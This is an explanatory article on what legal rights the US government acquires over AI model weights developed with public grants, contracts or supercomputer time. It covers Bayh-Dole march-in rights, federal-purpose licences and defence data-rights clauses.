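# What rights governments acquire over AI models built with public money or public compute

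## Model weights and the ways public money reaches them

Governments support AI research with grants, contracts and time on public supercomputers, and in return they usually reserve some legal right in the results. Lawmakers wrote most of those rights with patents, technical reports and ordinary software in mind. The rights fit large AI models poorly because most of a model's value lies in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine) can run the model. It is still an open question what rights a government acquires over weights that its money or computers helped produce, even in the United States, where the clauses reserving such rights are most developed.

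### Holding a copy and renting access

Someone who holds a model's weights decides which version to run, which requests to refuse, what to record and when to withdraw the model. Most users of a leading model never hold its weights. They send questions to the developer's servers, and the developer makes these decisions.

*Genesis-Science-1* (Arcee, 2026) lists several practical reasons for an institution to want a copy of a model's weights. A bank, a hospital or a national laboratory may need to keep one version stable for years, retrain it for a narrow field, and run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Arcee is an American developer of open weights (weights published for anyone to download and run, under a stated licence), so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but its technical description is right.

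Weights are also portable. A model with a trillion weights, or parameters, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes. By August the laboratory was running o3 on Venado, a government supercomputer, for work that included research on the ageing of plutonium (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Venado is on a classified network, so the laboratory could not use OpenAI's servers over the ordinary internet.

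Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once it has been released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, makes this point about public release and adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. A government agency with its own copy can physically keep running the model if the developer goes bankrupt or falls out with the agency, whatever the contract permits. But a government's power to prevent publication is useful only until the weights are published.

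The holder of a copy of the weights gets no later version unless the agreement provides for one. Without the training data and the code, the holder can run and adapt the model but would struggle to rebuild it.

### Five things a state might obtain

Talk of a government's "rights in a model" tends to run together five things that an agreement can grant separately:

1. Title: ownership of the model, or of a patent or copyright in it.
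2. A licence to use: permission to run the model without infringing the owner's rights.
3. Delivery of a copy: the actual handing over of the weights.
4. Power to license others: the ability to let a second company or agency use the model, or to make the owner let them.
5. Power to forbid use or release: the ability to stop the developer from running the model, selling it or publishing it.

Cooley's *US Government Rights in Technical Data, Software and Subject Inventions*, a law firm's primer for start-ups that take federal money, treats inventions separately from data and software. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs inventions. It lets a small business keep title to what it invents with federal funds if it reports the invention and files for a patent on time. If the business misses those steps, the government may take title. Normally, the government gets a non-exclusive, irrevocable, paid-up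 licence to practise the invention or to have someone else practise it on the government's behalf. The government also has what lawyers call a march-in right, which lets it require the owner to license third parties in limited circumstances, such as a failure to bring the invention into practical use.

Defence contracts cover data and non-commercial software with licences of varying breadth. Unlimited rights allow the government to use, copy, change and disclose the material for any purpose. Government-purpose rights allow agencies and their contractors to use it widely but not to release it commercially. Narrower licences keep the material mostly inside the government. For commercial software, the government typically gets only the licence any customer would get, with some federal adjustments.

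For a government, getting a copy as well as a licence matters more with model weights than with most inventions. An agency can use a patent licence on its own, because the patent office publishes the patent and a skilled engineer can build from it. A licence to use weights that sit on a company's servers gives the agency nothing to run. Because delivery matters so much, Cooley advises start-ups to limit deliverables to what the government truly needs, delay delivery where possible, and try to strike out terms that would let the government order more data later.

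At Los Alamos, a copy of OpenAI's model weights sits on a government machine, but the laboratory's announcement mentions no transfer of title and no right to pass the weights on. Saying that the government has a copy also needs some qualification, because a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* described that sharing as part of the plan from the start, so a licence covering only one laboratory's staff would have been of little use.

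Cooley's primer barely mentions any government power to forbid what a developer does with its work. The narrower defence licences protect the developer by limiting what the government can do with the developer's material. The closest thing to a restriction on the developer is a manufacturing rule, which bars an owner from granting an exclusive licence to use or sell a federally funded invention in the United States unless the licensee agrees to make the resulting products substantially there. An agency that wanted to stop a company from releasing a model would need title, a specially negotiated clause or a law unrelated to funding.

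### The routes of public support

Public support can reach a developer by at least seven routes, and the government's rights vary by route. A grant pays for research that the recipient proposes and runs, for a public purpose rather than the agency's own use. A cooperative agreement is similar, but agency staff take a substantial part in the work. Under a procurement contract, the government buys something for itself, so delivery terms matter more than they do on the other routes. An "other transaction" is a US agreement that is not a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement, and the parties can negotiate most of its intellectual-property terms.

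Some public support comes in forms other than research funding. A compute allocation gives a team time on a publicly owned or leased computer, but no cash. A state may also share a machine with a company, or lease one. Department of Energy slides for a 2026 funding call list three partnered systems, Lux with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. According to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, and it entered the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14 in November 2026. A government can also buy equity, which gives it a shareholder's votes and dividends but no licence to the weights unless it negotiates one separately.

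Public money can reach a single model by several routes. A university group might develop a training method under a grant, test it on public compute, found a company, train a commercial model with investors' money and then sell it to a defence ministry. It is not obvious which of these steps "made" the weights, and the answer may decide whose terms apply.

### How much of the frontier is public

Private companies, not governments, finance most of the frontier models of late 2026, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same companies dominate the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site was the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts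 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Companies split these data centres among many jobs, so the better comparison is with the computation used to train one model. Developers usually keep that number secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a forum post by backslashN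 (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, since the disclosure covers only most of the models.

At its ranked speed, the fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 TOP500 list would take about 17 months to do 10^26 operations. That machine is LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second. The next three machines, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all belong to US national laboratories and would take longer. But the ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, whereas developers train models with lower-precision numbers that AI chips process many times faster. A machine built on such chips would therefore finish much sooner than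 its ranked speed suggests.

Counting chips gives a fairer estimate. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, about 40% of its theoretical peak, Venado would need about three years to complete the training. A public machine with ten times as many chips would need a little under four months, if it did nothing else. By Epoch AI's count, the New Carlisle site had computing power equal to 300,000 of Nvidia's similar H100 chips in June 2025. On the same assumption, it would have needed about ten days. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

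A public machine could, in principle, host a training run of the size that produced several leading models in 2026, which makes the legal question more pressing than the size of private data centres would suggest. In practice, a public machine rarely spends four months on one job, because hundreds of research groups are waiting to use it, and a developer also needs computing time for experiments before the final run. Chips are also going to AI data centres, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links that demand to the low turnover among supercomputers. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, the fewest in the list's history.

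Cash awards are proportionally smaller. The Department of Energy's 2026 call offered $293 million in total for projects under the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science. The larger awards run from $6 million to $15 million over three years. If a team spent all $15 million on computing, leaving nothing for salaries, it would get about 10^25 operations at roughly two dollars per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed above. That is a tenth of Anthropic's ceiling but still enough for a substantial model.

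### The nearest cases

No frontier model yet clearly owes its existence mainly to public money, but several arrangements come close. Los Alamos has a privately trained model on a public machine. Genesis-Science-1, a planned open-weight model from Arcee and the Department of Energy, draws on public scientists and public data, though Arcee secured the computing power. Reflection AI, another developer of open-weight models, agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the national laboratories, as Axios reported in *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The department had also signed memorandums with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission*. Projects below the frontier are more numerous. The Genesis Mission's first year produced 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission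 Awards* (2026), and any that trains a model with public funds raises the same question, on a smaller scale, of what rights the government acquires.

There are four views on what rights the state gets, or should get, over a model built with public money or compute. On the most expansive reading of current law, public funding already gives the state strong rights in the weights. On a stricter reading, the state gets only what it paid for and received. Others would have the parties negotiate these rights in each agreement before work starts. A fourth group thinks the public should get either openly published weights or a share of the proceeds. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether weights are legally an invention, data or software; whether time on a public computer counts as public funding; how often governments have used the rights they hold; and whether any of those rights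 allow them to stop, delay or compel a model's deployment.

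## The view that funding already gives the state strong rights

On the broadest reading of current US law, the government needs no new powers over the models it helps to fund, because its standard funding terms already protect the public's interest. An agency can use what its money produced and let its contractors do the same. It can also make an owner share an invention that sits idle or reaches the public only on unreasonable terms. If the public still gets little in return, people who hold this view blame the agencies for not using their rights.

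The most detailed case for this view comes from Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit group that campaigns for affordable medicines, and it was not made about AI models. In a note for journalists, *A quick FAQ on Bayh-Dole Act march-in rights*, KEI accuses funding agencies of letting patent holders "get away with murder". It adds that the government's royalty-free licence is a stronger tool than march-in, and that an aggressive president would use it. The papers KEI sent to the Commerce Department in 2024 deal with drug costs, reasonable-pricing clauses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an exclusive licence on Army medical patents.

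Authors Alliance, a non-profit that speaks for writers who want a wide readership, makes a similar argument about scholarly articles. It says a clause included in federal grants since 1976 already allows agencies to put funded articles online for free.

The Commerce Department applied this view to university patents in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to license Harvard's patents to others or take title to them, CBS News reported. He then went further in an Axios interview, *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025), arguing that the taxpayer "should get half the benefit" of patents from funded research. The threat to Harvard relied on existing law, but the claim to half the benefit did not. Lutnick also said that the government now gets "zero" from the patents it pays for. It does get almost no cash, but the Bayh-Dole Act gives it legal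 rights in those patents.

To test how far these arguments apply to AI, suppose the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, gives a university a grant to build a language model for chemistry. The researchers devise a new training method, write the code, assemble a data set and train the model. The university then gives a start-up an exclusive licence to all of it, and the start-up sells access to the model through its own servers.

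### Which inventions the Bayh-Dole Act covers

The Act gives the government rights in "subject inventions", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes as inventions that the funded party conceived, or first actually reduced to practice, in work under a funding agreement. Conceiving an invention means having the complete idea of it, and reducing it to practice means, roughly, building it and showing that it works. Either is enough, so the Act applies if a professor thought of the training method years before the grant but first got it to work with NSF money.

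The definition is just as broad about money. A funding agreement is a contract, grant or cooperative agreement for research that the government funds "in whole or in part", and KEI stresses "in part". A $2 million grant towards a $50 million project would be enough, provided the method came out of work the grant helped pay for.

The invention must also be one that "is or may be patentable". A new training method might well qualify, but it is much less clear whether the weights could. The patent half of this view depends heavily on whether they do.

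Even a broad definition leaves gaps that matter for AI research. In a separate section of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted scholarships, fellowships, training grants and other awards made mainly for education. If a doctoral student on a federal fellowship invented a method and no other federal money supported the work, the government would get no rights in it.

The other gap comes from the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Stanford v. Roche*, which Authors Alliance's *Why Bayh-Dole has nothing to do with public access to articles* (2025) recounts. A Stanford researcher had promised that he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. He later signed a form at a company, Cetus, saying he "does hereby assign" inventions made through his access there. Stanford lost because its form only promised a future transfer, while the company's transferred the rights immediately. The Court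 held that the Bayh-Dole Act does not by itself move an invention from the inventor to the university. Universities then rewrote their forms, but the same problem could still arise when a professor works part-time for an AI company. If the company gets title to the professor's method first, the method may never become an invention "of the contractor", and the government's rights may never arise.

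### Disclosure and loss of title

The university keeps title to a subject invention only if it completes several steps on time. A June 2026 guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner lists the deadlines. The university must disclose the invention to the agency within two months of the inventor's written report to its patent staff. It then has two years to elect title, which means declaring in writing that it will keep ownership. After that it has a year to file a patent application, or less if an earlier publication or sale has brought the deadline forward.

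Publication shortens these deadlines, and AI researchers tend to publish quickly. If the inventor reports the method on 1 March 2027, the university must tell the NSF by 1 May and would normally have until May 2029 to elect title. But if the researchers post a paper about the method on 1 April 2027, US law gives them one year, until 1 April 2028, to file for a patent, and the NSF can demand a decision on title as early as 1 February 2028.

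The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* lets the government take title to an invention if the university discloses it late, does not elect to keep title, or does not file for a patent. This is the most severe penalty in the Act. Regulators removed a time limit on such claims during President Trump's first term, so a university can still lose its patent over an old lapse in paperwork.

The duty to disclose makes it risky to keep a funded method secret. It covers inventions that may be patentable, whether or not the university wants a patent. If the university declines to elect title, the agency can claim the invention and apply for the patent itself.

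If researchers publish a method and do not apply for a patent within a year, nobody can patent it, everyone may use it, and the government's special rights in it are worth nothing. The threshold for publication is low. Authors Alliance cites a case in which a conference talk, with copies of the paper for six people, was enough.

Even when the government takes title, it gets a patent on a way of training models, while the weights of the chemistry model stay on the start-up's servers.

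An agency that wants more can ask for it at the outset. The Act lets it restrict or remove the university's right to title in "exceptional circumstances", if it determines that this would better serve the Act's aims. The agency must send the Commerce Department a written analysis within 30 days of the award, and the university can contest the decision. A separate exception covers intelligence agencies that need to protect their activities. The NSF could therefore have reserved title to the chemistry project's inventions when it made the grant, but not after seeing how well the model performed.

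The Act also protects what the university and its partners invented without federal money. The funding agreement cannot require them to license those inventions to third parties unless the agency's head personally approves the clause and signs a justification. Before enforcing the clause, the head must also find, on the record and after an opportunity for a hearing, that others need the invention to use the results of the funded work. If the chemistry model depends on a partner company's older patent, the grant alone gives the government no rights in that patent.

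### The free licence

Usually the university meets its deadlines and keeps title. The agency then gets a free, worldwide licence that lets it have others practise the invention "for or on behalf of the United States". KEI calls this licence the stronger tool because of that phrase. In a second guide that June, Foley & Lardner warned investors that the licence extends to any third party acting at the government's direction. The firm considers the licence immaterial for products sold mainly to private customers, but potentially serious where the government is the main buyer.

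For the chemistry model, this means the NSF could pay a rival company to train another model for government use with the same patented method. The university and its start-up could not demand a royalty or sue the rival for infringement. But the licence would not entitle the rival to the start-up's weights, so the rival would have to train the model itself.

Even without the free licence, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code lets the government, and contractors acting with its authorisation and consent, use any patented invention or copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get a court order to stop them and can only sue the government for reasonable compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. These rules apply regardless of who funded the work.

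In *Compulsory License*, Shah (2021) describes march-in as the closest thing the United States has to a compulsory licence, a licence the state imposes on an unwilling owner. KEI disagrees, pointing to hundreds of recent contracts in which the government authorised and consented to a contractor's use of other people's patents. KEI has the stronger argument, at least for government use, because section 1498 applies to every US patent, while march-in applies only to funded ones.

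The free licence therefore only removes the government's obligation to pay for the training method, which it may use even without the licence. Section 1498 does not help the government obtain the weights either, because it covers patents and copyrights, whereas developers of closed models protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret.

### University of South Florida v. United States

The best example of the free licence in use is *University of South Florida Board of Trustees v. United States* (2024), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. The university owned a patent on genetically modified mice used in Alzheimer's research. A laboratory had produced and distributed the mice with the government's authorisation, so the university sued the government for compensation under section 1498. The government replied that it already had a free licence because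 an NIH grant had helped pay for the invention.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Hints at the Scope of Government's License Rights* (2024), the NIH had given the grant to the Mayo Clinic, and scientists at South Florida did part of the work. They first got the invention to work months before the two institutions signed the subcontract that let Mayo pay South Florida. South Florida argued that no funding agreement covered its work at that point. The court disagreed, holding that the Act allows a funding agreement to pay for work already done and that South Florida had accepted NIH money for this work. The mice were therefore a subject invention, so the government owed nothing.

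The judges also observed, in a passage that the law firm Fitch Even quotes, that work under a grant often goes ahead "without waiting for the inking of a subcontract". The same would be true of AI projects with several partners. If the NSF funded one university to build the chemistry model, and a partner university got the training method working in March but signed its subcontract in June, the government would probably still have its licence.

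The decision should be read narrowly. The National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Weighs in on Temporal Rigidity* (2024) states the holding as a rule about subcontractors who do grant-funded work before the paperwork is complete. A company that trained a model entirely with investors' money and won a federal grant a year later would be in a different position. The laboratory in the case was also already producing the mice, so it needed only permission, whereas an agency that wants a closed model also needs the weights.

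### Conditions on the owner, and large companies

A university that owns a subject invention also may not assign its US rights to another organisation without the agency's approval, unless that organisation manages inventions. It must share royalties with the inventors and, after expenses, spend the rest on research or education. Congress directed the money there rather than to the government, so Lutnick's "zero" is close to right about cash. The Treasury gets a share only from non-profit contractors that run government-owned laboratories. If a laboratory's net income from inventions in a year exceeds 5% of its annual budget, 15% of the excess goes to the Treasury. Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, calls it a "profoundly bad idea" to go further and manage federal research like a government-run venture fund.

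The university must also follow the Act's rule on American manufacturing. Unless the agency waived the rule, the start-up in the example would have to promise to make any products based on the invention substantially in the United States. It is unclear how the rule applies to a model, because the Act does not define manufacture. If the start-up trained the next version of its model in a Norwegian data centre and served it from Texas, an agency could argue that the product was made in either place.

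Congress wrote most of these duties for universities, other non-profits and small businesses. Large companies, which build most frontier models, come under a different provision of the U.S. Code, which leaves title largely to agency policy but requires every funding agreement to include the free licence and march-in rights. NASA, for example, can waive its claim to title in a contractor's favour, but according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, it applies the march-in procedure to contractors that hold title this way. A large AI company that accepted a federal research contract would therefore have to give the government both rights in any subject invention. The manufacturing rule would not bind the company automatically, because it covers only small businesses, non-profits and those to whom they assign their rights.

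### The four march-in tests

The free licence covers the government's own needs, while march-in rights can open an invention to others, which is why campaigners for cheaper drugs have given them so much attention. The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* lets the agency that funded an invention require the owner, or its exclusive licensee, to license a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. Outsiders may petition for this, but only the funding agency can decide. In the chemistry example, that agency is the NSF, so the Department of Energy could not march in even if it wanted the method.

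The agency must find that action is necessary for at least one of four reasons:

1. The owner has not taken effective steps to achieve "practical application" of the invention in some field of use, or the agency does not expect it to do so within a reasonable time.
2. The owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying a health or safety need.
3. They are not reasonably satisfying a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
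4. The exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the university never obtained that promise or a waiver.

The government needs to meet only one of the four conditions for march-in, because the statute joins them with "or". KEI's FAQ describes them as four conditions that the government has to meet, which makes march-in sound harder than it is.

Most of the argument is about practical application. The Act's definition requires that someone actually be using the invention and that its benefits be "available to the public on reasonable terms". Love, Gil Abinader and Baker (2024), in comments to the Commerce Department, insist that these are separate duties, so that an owner who sells a product widely at an extortionate price has met only one of them. The text supports this reading, since the words about reasonable terms would otherwise be redundant. Nobody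 has settled how to tell when terms are unreasonable. KEI (2024) welcomed a 2023 draft of federal guidance that counted price as a factor, but gave it "a failing grade" for lacking a standard.

In the case of the chemistry model, the NSF would have its clearest claim under the first test if the start-up left the training method unused. If the start-up used the method but charged very high prices, or refused to serve university chemists, the NSF could argue that the public lacks access on reasonable terms. It could conceivably make a health or safety case too, for example if hospitals needed the method during an epidemic and the start-up could not meet demand. The public-use test would apply only if a federal regulation required some use of the invention, and the manufacturing test only if the start-up broke its promise or never made one.

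### The march-in procedure

The march-in process is slow by design. Under the eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*, the agency begins informally by writing to the owner to explain its concern and ask for a consultation. If the owner does not reply within 30 days, the agency may start a formal proceeding. If the two sides talk, the agency has 120 days afterwards to start one or drop the matter.

A formal proceeding opens with a written notice that gives the agency's reasons and names the fields of use in which it is considering licences. The owner has 30 days to object. If the objection raises a real dispute about the facts, an official conducts fact-finding, where the owner can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. Both sides then have 30 days to submit written arguments, and the owner can ask for an oral hearing. The head of the agency, or a delegate, must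 decide within 90 days of the end of the fact-finding or the hearing, whichever is later. If the agency misses that deadline, the proceeding lapses and the agency cannot march in on the same facts and reasons.

At their maximum, these periods total nine months or more, not counting the fact-finding, which has no deadline. Some of that time may be spent proving that the invention is a subject invention. *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that some patents on funded work fail to disclose the funding or name the wrong agreement.

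The owner then has 60 days to appeal to the Court of Federal Claims, which can affirm, reverse or modify the decision or send it back. Under the statute, an order based on lack of practical application or on public-use regulations has to wait until the appeals are over, but an order based on health and safety or on a manufacturing breach does not. The regulation, however, suspends every order against an owner until the appeals end, so the government loses the speed that Congress had preserved for emergencies. Someone arguing that the government already has strong rights has good reason to start by asking for that clause to be repealed.

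A drug patent can run for 20 years, so a delay of two or three years is painful but tolerable. But the start-up would probably have replaced its chemistry model several times in that time, though a patent on the training method might still matter.

### What a march-in licensee receives

Under the statute, a successful applicant receives only a patent licence, normally in return for a royalty. The start-up would not have to hand over its weights, code or data, or explain the many small choices that make a large training run succeed. The licensee could use the patented method without fear of a lawsuit, but it would have to find its own data, chips and engineers and train a model from scratch.

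The analogy with medicines is weakest here. A generic drug maker can buy the pill, analyse it and work out how to make the same compound, so the patent may be its main obstacle. The start-up's customers see the model's answers but never its weights. A rival could train a model to imitate those answers, but the result would only approximate the original.

March-in also applies only to funded patents, and many products rest on other patents as well. GAO describes a study in which researchers at the Department of Health and Human Services examined 63 drug products with at least one unexpired patent that disclosed federal funding. Only 13 were covered solely by such patents. A company that won a licence to the chemistry method might still need permission from the owners of other training techniques or chip designs.

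The drug campaigners' argument therefore applies only partly to AI. It works for a patented technique that rivals could use if they were legally allowed to. For a model whose value lies in secret weights, march-in removes the patent barrier, but secrecy may be the more important obstacle.

### The federal-purpose licence

Grant rules on copyright and data receive less attention than march-in, but they give the government a more direct route to the model and are probably the better argument for this view. The central clause, in the eCFR's *Intangible property* (section 200.315 of title 2), lets a grant recipient hold the copyright in a work it developed under the award. The agency keeps a free, non-exclusive, irrevocable licence to copy, publish or use the work "for Federal purposes", and may let others do the same.

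Harbeson reports in *Open Access and U.S. Federal Information Policy*, a 2024 white paper for Authors Alliance and the open-access group SPARC, that all 26 federal grant-making agencies have adopted the licence in some form. The clause has to appear in the terms of the award because the regulation alone is not enough, and if an award has different wording, that wording controls. The Defense Department's version, reproduced in Authors Alliance's *LPOA—Appendix B* (2024), is nearly identical.

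Under copyright law, a signed, written non-exclusive licence survives a later transfer of the copyright. The NSF gets its licence when the university accepts the grant, before the start-up exists. The start-up's exclusive rights are therefore subject to the government's licence, and would remain so if the company were sold.

Harbeson also argues that when a federal grant funds only one of a work's joint authors, the government's licence still covers the whole work, because each joint author can license all of it without asking the others. If the university had built the chemistry model with an unfunded commercial partner, and the two were joint authors of the code, then on Harbeson's reasoning the government would have a licence to all of the code, including the parts the company wrote. Companies can avoid this by keeping their contributions separate, since joint authorship requires that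 the authors intended to merge their work into one.

The main limit on the licence is the phrase "Federal purposes", which the regulation does not define. Harbeson thinks its meaning probably follows the licence's own aims of supporting research and giving the public a return on its money. That reading would comfortably cover a national laboratory testing the model, or another NSF grantee studying it. Giving the model to the start-up's competitor to sell would be much harder to justify. The boundary is contested even for articles. O'Connor examines the licence's limits in *Government Open Access Policies and the "Federal Purpose License"*, a report for the academic publishers' association STM, and treats the government's interpretation of the licence as still evolving.

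Since October 2024, the clause has expressly given the agency the right to require recipients to put funded works in public repositories of its choice. The regulation applies to "any work that is subject to copyright", which includes the chemistry project's training code, although the drafters clearly had articles in mind. If the weights were also subject to copyright, the NSF could order the university to publish them, but there is serious doubt that copyright protects weights at all.

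### The right to data

If copyright does not cover the weights, the government has another argument under the same regulation, which gives it the right to "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use the data produced under a Federal award", and to authorise others to receive and use that data for federal purposes. The right to obtain data lets the agency ask for a copy, which a patent or copyright licence does not. The government's own use of the data is not limited to federal purposes. If model weights are "data produced under a Federal award", the NSF can demand the chemistry model and publish it.

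The university's lawyers could argue from another part of the regulation, which defines "research data" as the factual records that scientists need to validate findings and excludes trade secrets and commercial information. Weights with commercial value seem to fall outside that definition. But the definition belongs to a rule about Freedom of Information Act requests, and the provision that gives the government its general right to data uses the broader term "data" without defining it. Either side could make a reasonable case. As with copyright, the terms of the award also matter. The Defense Department, for instance, includes its right to data in its grant terms, according to the eCFR.

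Even if the government lost the argument over weights, it would keep other substantial rights. The training code is a copyrighted work, so the agency has a licence to use it. The data set that the researchers assembled is data under almost any definition, though the licence cannot give the government rights in other people's text that the researchers copied into it. The free patent licence covers the training method. Together, these rights could let the NSF hire a contractor to train a close equivalent of the chemistry model for federal use without paying the university or the start-up, though it would still have to pay for the computing.

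## The view that the state gets only what it paid for and received

Contractors, universities and investors tend to see a funding agency as a customer rather than a part-owner. They think the agency should get a licence to the material it ordered and received, with rights that reflect its share of the cost, and that the developer should keep everything else.

This case is stronger for AI models than for most things governments buy. Suppose a company has spent $500 million of its investors' money on a general-purpose model, and the US Navy offers $20 million to adapt it to diagnose faults in ships' engines. If taking the $20 million allowed the Navy to give the weights to the company's rivals, the company would do better to refuse, or to offer an older model it no longer minds losing, which would leave the Navy with strong rights in a worse product. A start-up would have even more reason to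 refuse, because its weights may be the only valuable thing it can show investors.

The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for strong intellectual-property rights, argued in a letter to the White House science office that without such rights "capital will not flow to long-term, research-intensive innovation" (C4IP 2025). The letter is about patents, so its argument has to be extended to cover model weights. Two former directors of the US patent office chair the council, and the letter does not name its funders. The Bayh-Dole Coalition defends the Act in Congress, and the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) represents defence contractors. Law firms such as Cooley, which advises start-ups to deliver as little as possible, earn their fees from the companies whose rights are at stake.

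Much of what these groups want is already in the procurement rules, which are more detailed than the grant rules and kinder to developers.

### Civilian contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Its general data-rights clause, 52.227-14, appears in most civilian contracts that produce data, which here includes software. The Trump administration began rewriting the FAR in April 2025, and the council that maintains it posted the new text on patents, data and copyright that September (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 27*, Koses (2025) told staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, that the rewrite did not change the wording of the general clause. But the rewrite removed a policy section on balancing the government's need for data against contractors'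 proprietary interests.

Under the general clause, the government gets unlimited rights, including the right to publish, in data "first produced in the performance of a contract" (FAR, *Unlimited rights data*). It also gets unlimited rights in most other data the contractor delivers, except limited-rights data and restricted computer software. Limited-rights data are confidential technical or business information about things the contractor developed at private expense. Restricted computer software is privately developed software that is secret, confidential or under copyright. The contractor can usually withhold both and instead deliver a description of what the product does and how it connects to other equipment.

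The civilian clause ties rights only loosely to funding. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs pays $10 million towards a $50 million medical model, which a company trains under the contract. If the weights count as data, the department gets unlimited rights in them after paying a fifth of the cost, because the clause has no intermediate level of rights for shared funding. The company could avoid this by finishing the model before it signs the contract. If it then retrained the model lightly for the department, it could argue that the new weights were a minor modification of restricted software, and the clause exempts such modifications from unlimited rights.

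Copyright narrows the government's rights a little. A contractor normally needs the contracting officer's permission to claim copyright in software it wrote under the contract. If the officer agrees, the government keeps a broad licence but cannot distribute copies to the public, so an agency that hoped to publish a model would want to refuse permission.

### Who paid for development

Defence agencies replace the FAR's data rules with *Part 227* of the defence supplement to the FAR. The source of the money matters much more under Part 227, which generally sets the breadth of the licence by who paid for development. The supplement's clause 252.227-7013, *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), covers recorded scientific and technical information, and clause 252.227-7014, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), covers software. Since February 2026 contracting officers have used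 a single clause, 252.227-7989, in place of both, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, but the licence levels have not changed. The University of Dayton's research institute (UDRI) already uses a form, *Rights In Technical Data, Computer Software, and Computer Software Documentation* (2026), to ask subcontractors for any restrictions they claim under the new clause.

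"Private expense" covers any development cost that the company did not charge directly to a government contract, including costs it put into its general overhead. Defence contractors spread overhead across all their contracts, so the government may reimburse part of a research project that still counts as private.

The rule on fixed-price contracts, by contrast, favors the government. If the Navy agrees to pay $20 million for a new model and the company spends $30 million building it, the extra $10 million does not count as private money, and the Navy would be treated as having paid for everything. A company that takes a loss on a government contract to win later business therefore gets no extra rights for the money it loses.

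Officials are supposed to decide who paid for each separable part, down to a single subroutine of a program, but it is much harder to see how anyone would divide one set of model weights.

The table sets out the main licences.

| Licence | When it applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government funds paid for all the development | Use, change, publish or share the material for any purpose, including commercial ones |
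| Government-purpose rights | Government and private money both paid for development | Use it freely inside the government, and share it outside for government purposes only |
| Restricted rights | Private money paid for software that is not commercial | Run it on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it |
| Limited rights | Private money paid for the item or process that the technical data describe | Use the data inside the government, but not for manufacture |
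| Small-business data rights | The work falls under a small-business research award | Use it under limited or restricted rights for 20 years, then under government-purpose rights |
| Vendor's licence | The software is commercial | Whatever the vendor's licence allows |

Restricted rights suit a desktop program better than a large model. The standard licence forbids access from more than one terminal or processor unless the contract permits it, but a large model runs on many chips at once and may serve thousands of people. The Navy would have to negotiate a wider licence to make much use of the weights, and the company could refuse.

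Limited and restricted rights both have exceptions that let the government share the material with outsiders, such as contractors that help it oversee a programme or that make emergency repairs. The government must tell the owner, and recipients of restricted software may not reverse-engineer it.

### Government-purpose rights and the five-year period

Jointly funded projects usually fall under government-purpose rights. The defence clauses define a government purpose as "any activity in which the United States Government is a party". The definition expressly includes competitive procurement, cooperation with international defence organisations, and sales or transfers to foreign governments, but excludes commercial use.

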